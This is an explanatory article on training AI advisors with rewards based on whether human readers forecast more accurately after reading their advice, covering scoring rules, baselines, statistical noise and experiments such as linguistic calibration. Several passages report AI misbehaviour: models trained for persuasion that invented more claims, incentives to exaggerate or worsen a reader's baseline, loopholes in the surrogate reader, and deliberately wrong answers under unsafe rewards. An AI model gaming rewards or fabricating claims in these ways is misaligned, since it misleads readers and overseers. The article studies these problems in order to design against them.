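# Rewarding AI Advisors for Improving Human Forecasts

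## What does it mean to reward an AI advisor for a human's forecasting accuracy?

Developers who train an AI system to give advice need to measure how good the advice is. One way is to test whether people predict events more accurately after reading the advice than they did before. If they do, training can reward the system so that it gives more advice of that kind. The idea borrows from forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to public events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. It is also part of a line of research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. Researchers have built several parts of the scheme, but the complete version, in which an AI system learns from how accurately real people predict real future events, is still mostly a proposal.

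### One question, from first guess to score

Suppose the question is whether dockworkers at a certain port will go on strike before 30 June. In May, a person who follows the news a little puts the chance at 40%, the *baseline forecast*. An AI system, the *advisor*, then writes a page of text for this person, the *reader*, pointing out that the dockworkers' contract runs out on 15 June and that the last two rounds of talks both ended in a walkout. The reader moves to 60%, the *advised forecast*. On 20 June the dockworkers walk out.

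Someone must now decide how the question turned out, under rules that the organisers fixed in advance. Forecasters call this step *resolution*. The rules have to cover details such as whether a four-hour stoppage counts and whose report settles the question if the union and the port disagree. Suppose the rules required a stoppage of at least a day, confirmed by the port authority, and that the question resolves yes.

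The most common way to score the two forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The baseline forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, the advised forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the advisor earns the difference, 0.20. If the dockworkers had stayed at work, the advisor would have lost 0.20 for the same advice. The main alternative is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, where higher is better. With natural logarithms, the reader's score rises from −0.92 to −0.51. The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives a very low probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.1% scores only slightly worse.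 Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the log score has no lower limit.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they truly believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as one that uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Under that rule, someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so exaggeration is rewarded. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.24 for an honest 60% and 0.40 for 100%. This property matters for rewarding an advisor because comparing the reader's forecasts before and after the advice measures what the reader learned only if the reader gives honest beliefs both times.

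The reward is then used for *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. An advisor trained this way might write eight different pages about the strike, and each page would need its own readers. This quickly gets expensive, which is one reason to use a *surrogate reader*, a model that imitates how human readers would forecast.

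The advisor learns very little from one strike. If 60% really was the right probability, given everything anyone could have known in May, then the advice earns 0.20 six times in ten and loses 0.20 four times in ten. The average gain is 0.04, and it takes roughly a hundred independent questions like this one to distinguish a gain that small from luck. It also takes many forecasts to assess *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A person who gives every port the long-run average strike rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about this particular port. The Brier and log scores reward calibration, but they also reward distinguishing ports where a strike is more likely from those where it is less likely.

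### Why wait for the outcome?

The hope is that actual outcomes can be used to score advice that the reader can't evaluate. In May the reader may be unable to tell whether the page about the dockworkers is sound, perhaps because the advisor knows far more about labour disputes or because the argument is too long to follow. The score in July depends only on two numbers and on whether a strike took place. The same calculation would work for an advisor much more capable than its readers, which is where other forms of supervision look weakest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes forecasting accuracy in its article *AI for AI for Epistemics* as a case where "ground truth", a usable standard of correctness, is relatively easy to obtain. It is much harder to obtain for a tool that clarifies concepts, because people struggle to tell a real clarification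 from a merely satisfying one.

The more familiar approach is to ask people to rate the advice. This works on any subject and doesn't require waiting for the outcome, and it may be good enough for a great deal of ordinary advice. But a rating measures how the advice struck the reader, rather than whether it improved their forecast. Forethought warns that training AI on what people find helpful could favour persuasiveness over truth.

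Some evidence for this worry comes from a tournament on world politics that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters could attach a written explanation to each probability, and people rated the explanations. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation's rating had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of its forecast, but .62 with the explanation's length (strictly, the square root of its word count). Length had essentially no bearing on accuracy. If these raters are any guide, it would be much easier for an advisor trained on approval to raise its score by writing more than by being right.

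Over a forecaster's whole season, the ratings still correlated with accuracy at .40. In a second, independent set of forecasts, helpfulness ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the automated measure that Karvetski and colleagues had developed. But these results concern the accuracy of the person who wrote the explanation, which is only an analogy to how an explanation affects its reader. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments on readers by Buçinca and colleagues. In one, people's trust in different styles of explanation, and their preferences among them, failed to predict how well they did on the task. In the other, people gave the least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most.

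If a developer compares the forecasts before and after the advice but ignores the outcome, the advisor is rewarded only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which language models were rewarded for shifting a receiver's beliefs, regardless of the truth. They got much better at it. With a stubborn receiver, one small model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Over 100 training steps, the number of claims the model made up also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Scoring against the outcome removes part of the incentive to make things up, because the advisor loses points when a reader moves the wrong way, though it still gains points when a made-up claim happens to move the reader the right way.

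### Why keep the reader?

A developer could instead leave the person out and train the AI system to state probabilities itself. Researchers have done this repeatedly, and this work is much further along than the training of advisors. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with eight billion parameters that was trained on about 50,000 questions from the news, with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five versions of one larger model, each trained on the same questions with a different proper scoring rule. The choice of rule should not matter in the limit, because all five favour the same honest forecast, but it did affect the results. The version trained on the Brier score finished with the best Brier score, and the version trained on the log score finished with the best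 log score and the smallest calibration error.

*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that any model that maximises the training reward also forecasts as well as the available information allows, given a suitable proper score and no leak of the outcome to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes FutureWorld, a system in which a direct forecaster looks up evidence on unresolved questions and receives its reward after they resolve. A drawback, according to the survey, is that such rewards are sparse and late.

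Anyone who only wants a forecast is probably better served by an AI that forecasts directly. Such a system is simpler, needs no human readers, and can be scored on its own forecasts with a proper scoring rule. But people may not learn anything from it. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden imagines an AI system that trains to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a list of projected prices.

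An AI can also be much better at a task than at helping a person do it. Shu and colleagues asked people to tell AI-written posts from human-written ones, using hints from leading AI systems about what to look for. The people were right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance, while a language model playing the part of a participant was right 76.4% of the time. The hints did not convey to people whatever the model was picking up on. Rewarding a model for the reader's accuracy targets this gap directly, which rewarding it for its own accuracy does not.

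### From human tournaments to AI advisors

The idea of rewarding explanations for their effect on other people's forecasts predates its use for AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, were designing tournaments for human teams about threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They thought ordinary tournaments rewarded the wrong thing, or at least too few things. A probability without an explanation rarely persuades a policymaker, and a forecaster can be right for bad reasons.

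In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", which involved no AI advisor. Each team would write explanations, and the opposing team would read them and revise its forecasts. To win, a team would have to "develop explanations that help fellow X-risk forecasters" (X-risk is short for existential risk). Its explanations would be scored by the average improvement in the readers' Brier or log scores, which is in effect the same quantity as the 0.20 in the strike example. A team that persuaded its rivals to make worse forecasts would lower its own score, so the rewards would go to "educators, not demagogues". Karger and colleagues also wanted the reading team to be penalized for accepting a bad explanation or ignoring a good one. This also matters for AI advisors, because rewarding an advisor for its readers' accuracy means little if the readers do not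 care about being accurate.

Davidson (2023) brought AI systems into this work in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, which suggested having them argue for statements that researchers already know to be true or false, to learn which ways of arguing mislead people and which favour the truth. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) generalised the suggestion, proposing that strategies that reliably help people on questions with known answers may also help where no answer is available, as in much of philosophy. This is plausible, but it is also the step most open to doubt, since philosophical reasoning may differ in kind from predicting whether a strike will happen.

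In Finnveden's August 2024 essay, the role of forecasting in this plan depends on how far ahead the question looks. Tomorrow's news provides so much data that an AI system can learn to predict it by practice alone, picking up even rules of thumb that nobody could put into words. For events more than a year away, he expects no outcomes to train on, so developers will have to rely on human feedback. Forecasts of 1 to 12 months have too few outcomes for an AI system to learn by practice alone, but enough to show which kinds of reasoning do better than others. Finnveden wants to use this middle range as a "lab" for finding out which interactions between people and AI systems lead to accurate forecasts and which types of argument tend to work. In a separate test, a team would try to make the AI subtly misleading. The lessons would then guide the feedback that people give on the distant questions,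 so he wants them in a form people can understand, such as a finding on whether arguments from analogy tend to work, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results. Like Davidson's, this is a research plan, and Forethought published no experiment with it.

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models a series of experts who report one after another to a supervisor who has to predict an event. Each expert is paid for improving the supervisor's prediction, as measured by the log score. Explanations are valuable in this model because experts share sources. If two of them have read the same newspaper story, a supervisor who sees only their probabilities counts the story twice, while one who also sees their reasons can count it once. But the payment alone doesn't motivate experts to explain their reasons, because a bare probability would move the supervisor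 just as far and takes less effort to write. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that giving one's true belief and true reasons is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by doing otherwise as long as the rest do the same.

An AI advisor with a good record could write only "85%" on the page about the dockworkers. When a trusting reader copies the figure, the score improves, but the AI has made the forecast and the person has only entered it. Whoever builds an advisor has to decide whether to allow this.

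Shu and colleagues have come closest so far to training an advisor. They fitted a surrogate reader to real people's decisions, then used it to train a model that could offer hints but no verdict. When they tested the hints on new participants, the participants' estimated accuracy was 63.7%, more than eight points above the best of three other training methods. However, they used the task about AI-written posts, which differs from forecasting in two ways. The right answers existed before training started, so nobody had to wait for an event, and participants gave a verdict on each post instead of a probability.

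## How is a change in a human forecast turned into a reward?

The advisor's reward of 0.20 in the strike example was for a single question. Training depends on the average reward over many questions, and short algebra shows what an advisor has to do to raise that average.

### The improvement reward

Let p be the true probability of the event, in the sense of the best estimate anyone could have made from what was known at the time. For someone who states the probability q, the expected Brier score is

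p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair expects a Brier score of 0.25 on each toss.

The *improvement reward* is the baseline forecast's Brier score minus the advised forecast's Brier score. Both forecasts concern the same event, so the p(1 − p) term cancels. If the reader moves from q₀ to q₁, the advisor's expected reward is

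(q₀ − p)² − (q₁ − p)².

Suppose the true chance of a strike was 70% and the reader moved from 40% to 60%. The advisor earns 0.20 seven times in ten and loses 0.20 three times in ten, for an average of 0.08. The formula gives the same result, 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

Once the baseline forecast is fixed, the advisor can only affect the second term, and it does best when the reader ends up at 70%. Pushing the reader to 80% earns no more than stopping at 60%. Pushing the reader to 100% earns nothing on average, because the reader is then as far above the true probability as they started below it.

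All this assumes that the reader reports their beliefs honestly and that the advisor can't influence the baseline. An advisor that could first make the baseline worse would earn a larger reward for the same final forecast. An advisor whose readers habitually discount its advice would have a reason to exaggerate.

The reward depends heavily on how accurate the reader's forecast was before the advice. If the true chance is 70%, the reward for perfect advice is 0.09 when the reader starts at 40% but only 0.0025 when the reader starts at 65%. A developer can therefore compare two advisors fairly only by giving them similar readers and similar questions.

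### Choosing what to compare with

The option that requires the least forecasting is to drop the baseline and reward the advisor for the advised forecast's score alone, so each reader makes one forecast instead of two. For any given reader and question, the best advice stays the same, because subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which advice scores best. But the score mixes the quality of the advice with the difficulty of the question. Perfect advice about a strike with a 50% chance leaves an expected Brier score of 0.25, while useless advice about an event that everyone already puts near its true 5% chance leaves an expected score of about 0.05.

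Some of this problem disappears during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each page's reward with the group's average, which removes anything the rewards have in common. If a surrogate reader makes one baseline forecast and then reads eight pages separately, the same baseline score enters all eight rewards and cancels out, so the advisor learns what it would have learned from the advised score alone. This doesn't work with human readers, because a person who has read one page about the dockworkers can't forget it before reading the next. Each page needs its own readers, whose baseline forecasts differ, and subtracting each person's baseline score removes much of that difference.

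Subtraction can either reduce or increase the effect of luck on the reward for a single question. When a reader moves from 65% to 68% on an event with a true chance of 70%, the standard deviation due to the outcome (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 0.165 for the final score alone and 0.0275 for the improvement. For the reader who moves from 40% to 60%, it rises from 0.09 to 0.18. Those two forecasts lie on opposite sides of 50%, so an outcome that raises one score lowers the other, and the difference between them varies twice as much as the final score alone.

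*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that measured improvement against the same person's earlier forecast. In each round, participants gave an initial forecast, could then receive advice, and gave a final forecast. Improvement was the initial forecast's distance from the outcome minus the final forecast's distance. The participants' own score put 25% of its weight on the initial forecast and 75% on the final one. Any scheme like this seems to need some weight on the initial forecast, because if only the final one counted, participants could enter anything at first and the advisor would get credit for correcting a guess they didn't mean.

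This design can still credit or blame the advisor for things it didn't do. People who look at a question twice may improve just by thinking longer, or they may stick to the number they first wrote down, however good the advice. A control group avoids both problems. Some people forecast with the advice, others forecast without it, and the advisor's reward is the difference between the two groups' scores. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used such a group to judge an AI system that had learned when to offer advice. People helped by this system predicted better, on a quadratic score similar to the Brier score, than people who got advice every time, at random moments, or not at all. Without the group that got no advice, the experiment could have ranked the ways of advising but couldn't have shown that any of them helped.

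Comparing separate groups requires more people because differences between people add noise. Suppose forecasts about the strike are spread around 65% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the advice raises every forecast by 3 points. Even once the outcome is known, it takes roughly 200 people in each group to distinguish the resulting change in the Brier score from chance differences between the groups. A developer who can afford it could ask both groups to forecast twice, and give the control group some neutral text in between. Subtracting the control group's improvement removes the effect of reconsidering a forecast, and measuring each person's change from their own first forecast removes most of the differences between people.

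The baseline can also be a public forecast, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events to test and train AI forecasters, scores a forecast by how far its log score exceeds the market's. A market baseline takes no extra human effort and is hard to beat. After training in *Forecast-Dojo*, the forecaster in *AlphaBet* still trailed the crowd by 0.40.

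If the baseline is instead the reader's own forecast, an advisor may earn a large reward just by quoting the market price to someone who hadn't looked it up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in AI forecasters, which can find market probabilities in their training data or search results. Comparing a model that has done this with the market is circular. A developer who wants the advisor to contribute something new could show readers the price before they make their baseline forecast.

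Human forecasting platforms have used crowd baselines for longer, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) lists several ways they distort incentives. Forecasters who want a good average do best to skip questions on which the crowd is already nearly right, because even someone who knows that an event won't happen gains almost nothing if the crowd puts it at 5%. Forecasters also gain by keeping information to themselves, because rivals who read it become harder to beat. On the platform Metaculus, eight of the ten top-ranked forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of their questions.

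The first of these incentives matters for an advisor only if it can choose its questions. The second doesn't apply to a single advisor, which is rewarded only if its reader learns something, but it could apply when several advisors compete for credit over the same reader.

An advisor can also be less accurate than its reader and still have useful information to add. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.190, clearly worse than the 0.151 of the prediction market Polymarket on the same questions. Yet in simulated bets against the market's prices, the forecaster made a return of about 10%, almost entirely on questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. The simulation involved no advice, but it shows how a weaker forecaster can have information that a stronger one lacks. The improvement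 reward would give an advisor credit for that information, provided the reader can tell when to follow the advice.

### Why small gains need many questions

When the reader already knows a lot, the reward is mostly noise. In the earlier example, where the reader moves from 65% to 68% and the true chance is 70%, the expected gain is 0.0025 − 0.0004 = 0.0021. The advisor earns about 0.020 if the event happens and loses about 0.040 if it doesn't. The reward's standard deviation is 0.0275, about thirteen times the expected gain.

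Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by the square root of n. A common rough test for ruling out luck requires the average to be at least two standard errors above zero, which here takes (2 × 0.0275 / 0.0021)², or about 690 questions. With that many questions, an advisor with exactly this much skill would still fail the test about half the time, because its measured average is as likely to fall below the expected gain as above it. It would need about 1,400 questions to pass four times in five. For the reader who moved from 40% to 60%, about 20 questions are enough to reach two standard errors.

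The number of questions needed depends on the distance between the true probability and the midpoint of the two forecasts. Halving that distance quadruples the number. This makes the method harder to use for the readers a developer would most like to help, such as experienced analysts, because they may start close to the best available estimate.

Recruiting more readers doesn't solve this. A thousand people could show precisely how the page about the dockworkers changes forecasts, but they would all be forecasting the same strike at the same port. Training can use noisy rewards without establishing whether each page helped, but the same arithmetic limits how fast the advisor can learn.

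The figure of 690 also assumes that the questions resolve independently, which questions drawn from the same news rarely do. Ten questions about the port might cover whether the dockworkers strike by 30 June, whether the employers sign a new contract by then, whether shipping rates rise, and so on. If a mediator unexpectedly settles the dispute on 10 June, most of these resolve together, and an advisor that had stressed the two failed rounds of talks loses on nearly all of them for a single mistake. If the rewards within such a batch have a correlation of 0.5, ten questions carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A test that needed 690 independent questions would need about 3,800 in such batches.

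Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this problem, which treat questions from a shared source as a group when calculating the uncertainty. *AlphaBet* similarly resamples whole events, because its test set contains 797 combinations of event and forecast date but only 230 events. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with each other and with people, treat every question as independent. The paper acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in its results, but suggests that the variety of its topics makes this less of a concern.

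*ForecastBench* also explains that comparing two forecasters on the same questions gets more information out of a fixed number of questions. If one forecaster beats the other by the same small margin every time, a paired comparison will detect it no matter how much both scores vary from question to question. An advisor's developer could test an old and a new version this way, with different readers but the same questions.

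### Brier score or log score?

The improvement reward works with the log score too. The expected reward is then

p ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)),

which is also highest when the reader ends up at p. In the middle of the scale, the choice makes little difference. For the move from 65% to 68%, the expected log gain is 0.0047 and its standard deviation 0.062, so the number of questions needed is again about 690.

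The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1%, and the advice moves a reader's forecast from 2% to 0.1%. The Brier score raises the advisor's expected reward by 0.00002, because 0.1% is slightly closer to 1% than 2% is. The log score lowers it by 0.011, because the forecast has gone from twice the true chance to a tenth of it. An advisor trained on the Brier score therefore has almost nothing to gain from correcting a reader who treats a one-in-a-hundred disaster as one in a thousand, though that could be the most useful correction on questions about pandemics or nuclear war.

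Under the log score, the advisor would lose infinitely many points if a single reader typed 0% for something that then happened. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes this problem in the design of an app in which people practise stating probabilities. One terrible prediction can outweigh all the others, so it takes many more predictions to measure a person's skill, and the person may lose the motivation to continue.

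Developers usually respond by setting a floor. Both *Forecast-Dojo* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the penalty to about 6.9. But a careful estimate of 0.00001 then gets the same score as a careless 0. *AlphaBet* points out that the floored score is no longer strictly proper over the whole range.

Open questions add a difficulty because the forecaster has to choose an answer as well as a probability. If the question is who will be the next prime minister, a forecaster scored only on calibration could name someone absurd, give 0% confidence and get a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that adding a point for a correct answer fixes this when calibration is scored with the Brier score. A model that honestly reports a chance c of being right then has an expected reward of c², so it does best by choosing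 the answer most likely to be right.

The same remedy fails with the log score. The expected reward falls as c rises from zero to about 27%, and an honest best guess needs about a 65% chance of being right before it earns more than a deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations are safe. Adding the Brier score is safe only if its weight is no greater than the reward for correctness. The paper also reports that models trained on unsafe combinations sometimes give deliberately wrong answers on practical datasets. An advisor whose readers answer open questions could have a similar incentive, since a reader who confidently rejects a hopeless answer would score better than one who is unsure about a plausible answer.

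### What training AI forecasters has shown

The best evidence on how these choices work in practice comes from experiments in which AI systems state the probabilities themselves. These experiments have no human reader, so they are evidence only about the scoring and training half of the scheme.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026) is the most direct test. It compares five proper scoring rules using the open model GPT-OSS-120B, with 7,076 yes/no questions from the news for training and 965 others for testing. Three of the rules are standard: the Brier, log and spherical scores. The other two are "beta" rules, which give extra weight to errors in one part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, with forecasts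 grouped into ten bands.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 |

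Every rule improved on the original model, though Beta(8,8) left calibration almost as poor as before. Beta(8,8) concentrates on forecasts near 50%, which may have been the wrong range because fewer than 30% of the events happened.

The Brier version's narrow lead on the Brier score is weak evidence because each result in the table comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log versions three times each, the log version came out slightly ahead on average, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. By the paper's statistical estimate, the repeated runs still showed more relevant information in the Brier-trained forecasts and less random variation in the log-trained ones. Less random variation might suit an advisor better if each reader sees only one page and can't average several.

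The way GRPO scales rewards appears to matter more than the choice between these two scores. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. *AlphaBet* proves that the subtraction preserves the incentive of a proper score, but the division can shift the probability that training favours. Suppose a model's forecasts for some event are scattered closely around 10%, which is also the true chance. When the event doesn't happen, the forecasts all get nearly the same Brier score, and when it does happen, their scores differ much more. Dividing by the spread removes this difference in scale, so an occasion when the event happens changes the model no more than one when it doesn't. By *AlphaBet*'s formula, training then pushes the model as if the true chance were about 1%.

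In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, this division steadily worsened the forecasts under both the Brier and the log reward. The share of correct top answers hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues had seen the same overconfidence in 2025. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the extreme forecasts under standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. An advisor's pages would probably be compared in groups in the same way, so the same division could teach the advisor to push readers towards certainty.

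Even without the division, the model started to mix Chinese into its English and to write sentences that broke off or made no sense. For their larger runs, on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 machine-generated ones, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, passages in other languages and missing explanations. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it could use outcomes it had already learned. The penalties made the bad text rarer but didn't eliminate it, and 13.1% of the forecasts were still extreme.

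A model that forecasts directly loses little reward for writing garbled text, as long as its final number is good. People can't use garbled advice, so a reward based on how much real people's forecasts improve should discourage it without a special rule. This is less certain when a model stands in for the human reader, because it may extract a number from text that no person could follow.

The December 2025 experiments in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compared three rewards on open questions. Rewarding only correct answers made the model so overconfident that its calibration-based score fell below zero, the score it could have earned by always claiming 0% confidence. The second reward was the combination of Brier score and correctness described above, under which an honest guess with chance c of being right earns c² on average. The model was well calibrated, but it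 answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, probably because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for giving up. The third reward added another full point for correctness, which raises that average to 0.0525. With it, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss on the calibration-based score. The comparison used only 207 validation questions, so the exact figures are rough, but the drop from 40% to 4% is too large to be an accident of the sample.

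Most of this work trains models on past events, but *FutureWorld* (2026) reports training on live questions for eight consecutive days. The reward was the negative Brier score, and any answer that wasn't a valid probability received the worst possible score, −1. Accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose from one day's model to the next. Daily training on live questions favours questions that resolve quickly.

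*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model for a single realised outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. In a direct forecaster this affects the reasoning behind the number, but an advisor's reasoning is what the human forecaster reads. If an advisor argued badly that a strike was coming and one happened to follow, the reward would make it more likely to write similar arguments.

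Scoring several forecasts of each event is one way to get more training data from it. *AlphaBet*'s forecaster made forecasts on different dates for its 1,028 training events, which gave it 3,965 forecasting tasks. This lowered its Brier score on the test set to 0.626, from 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. (These scores sum the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with those above.) An advisor could similarly write about the dockworkers in March, April and May and learn from all three pages, although all three would still depend on the same strike.

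Another test in *AlphaBet* comes closer to advice. It gave other AI systems the news articles that the paper's model had found before and after training, and asked them to make forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.725 with no articles, 0.623 with those found by the untrained model and 0.612 with those found by the trained one (lower is better). Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similar amount. Training the forecaster on its own accuracy therefore made it slightly more useful to others, but most of the benefit came from having articles at all. The test used only language models as recipients, and the forecaster's training did not reward it for helping them.

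## Has a language model been trained this way?

Language models have been trained partly this way. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write paragraphs from which a reader could form well-calibrated probabilities. The reward was the log score of the reader's forecast. This is closer to forecasting than the yes-or-no verdicts that Shu and colleagues used, but the questions came from trivia quizzes, so here too the answers existed before training started.

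### From a quiz question to a reward

The aim was to stop language models from misleading people with confident mistakes. Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the probabilities that reader forms from its text are calibrated. A reader's probability for a single question is easy to score, whereas there is no obvious way to score a whole paragraph, which may contain a dozen claims, each with its own degree of confidence.

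One question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. A second language model turned this into a request for a paragraph about the book. The trained advisor responded with some remarks about the plot and gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and any other book 5%. A reader who accepts these figures puts 75% on *Treasure Island*, the right answer, so the reward is ln 0.75 = −0.29. If the right answer had been *Tom Sawyer*, the reward would have been ln 0.05 = −3.0.

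This scheme has no baseline forecast, so the reward is the score of the advised forecast alone. Omitting the baseline matters little here, because Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore whatever they already knew, and a reader who knows nothing has no baseline worth subtracting. But that instruction also means the experiment can't show how much a reader with some knowledge of the subject would gain.

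### Learning to express doubt

The model was Llama 2 7B, released by Meta in 2023. It rarely wrote probabilities unprompted, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows sometimes. Band and colleagues therefore began with a stage they call summary distillation. For each of 10,000 questions, the original model wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, then merged the eight into one and turned the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If seven of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary might put the probability of that answer at just under 90%. Band and colleagues then trained Llama on the summaries until it could write a paragraph of this kind in one go.

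This works to the extent that a model's answers agree when it has learned the relevant fact and vary when it hasn't. But a model can also make the same mistake all eight times, and the summary will then express high confidence in a wrong answer.

### A surrogate reader in two parts

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 other questions. It ran for 1,500 steps with 512 paragraphs each, or about 770,000 paragraphs. Band and colleagues later paid crowdworkers $0.85 per task, and at that rate human readers would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even calling Claude for every paragraph would have been slow, so they used another 20,000 questions to train a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. Unlike the surrogate of Shu and colleagues, this one was trained on a language model's forecasts rather than people's.

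An open question has unlimited possible answers, so no model can output a probability for each one. Band and colleagues therefore use two models. One, with three billion parameters, reads the question and the paragraph and lists the answers that the paragraph suggests. The other, built on Llama 2 7B, estimates the probability of each listed answer given the paragraph. Answers not on the list get a probability of zero.

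Since the second model looks at one answer at a time, its probabilities need not add up to 100%, and this leaves a loophole. A paragraph that led the surrogate to put 100% on both *Treasure Island* and *Tom Sawyer* would earn ln 1 = 0, the best possible score, whichever of the two was right. Band and colleagues closed the loophole by subtracting

λ |1 − S|,

where S is the sum of the surrogate's probabilities. If a paragraph inflates every honest probability by a factor S, the log score rises by ln S and the penalty takes away λ(S − 1). Since ln S is never larger than S − 1, inflation loses points for any λ above 1. They used λ = 5, so naming two certain answers costs five points. Band and colleagues prove that the reward with this penalty is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. In practice they also set a floor of 0.0001 on the probabilities,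 which the proof doesn't cover.

Band and colleagues added a second penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first stage. It equals 0.1 times the logarithm of how many times more likely the advisor is to write the paragraph than it was after that stage. A paragraph that is now 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points, about as much as it would lose if the reader put 74% instead of 100% on the right answer. The surrogate only approximates a reader, and this penalty limits how far the advisor can exploit its mistakes. As a further check, they took the five versions of the advisor that the surrogate had scored highest and kept the one with the lowest calibration error when Claude was the reader.

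### How well it worked

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same questions with a simpler reward, given when the model's paragraph contained the correct answer. In the table below, "accuracy" is how often the reader's favoured answer was right or, for the biographies, the share of claims that were true. "Error" is the calibration error.

| Test | Reader | Trained for factual correctness | First stage only | Both stages |
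|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude | 63.3%, error 0.367 | 61.0%, error 0.166 | 64.7%, error 0.108 |
| TriviaQA | People | 59.6%, error 0.404 | 57.4%, error 0.163 | 60.1%, error 0.116 |
| Jeopardy questions | Claude | 64.1%, error 0.359 | 62.5%, error 0.162 | 65.7%, error 0.088 |
| School and college science | Claude | 56.1%, error 0.439 | 54.9%, error 0.313 | 56.9%, error 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Claude | 38.0%, error 0.620 | 38.5%, error 0.389 | 38.9%, error 0.342 |
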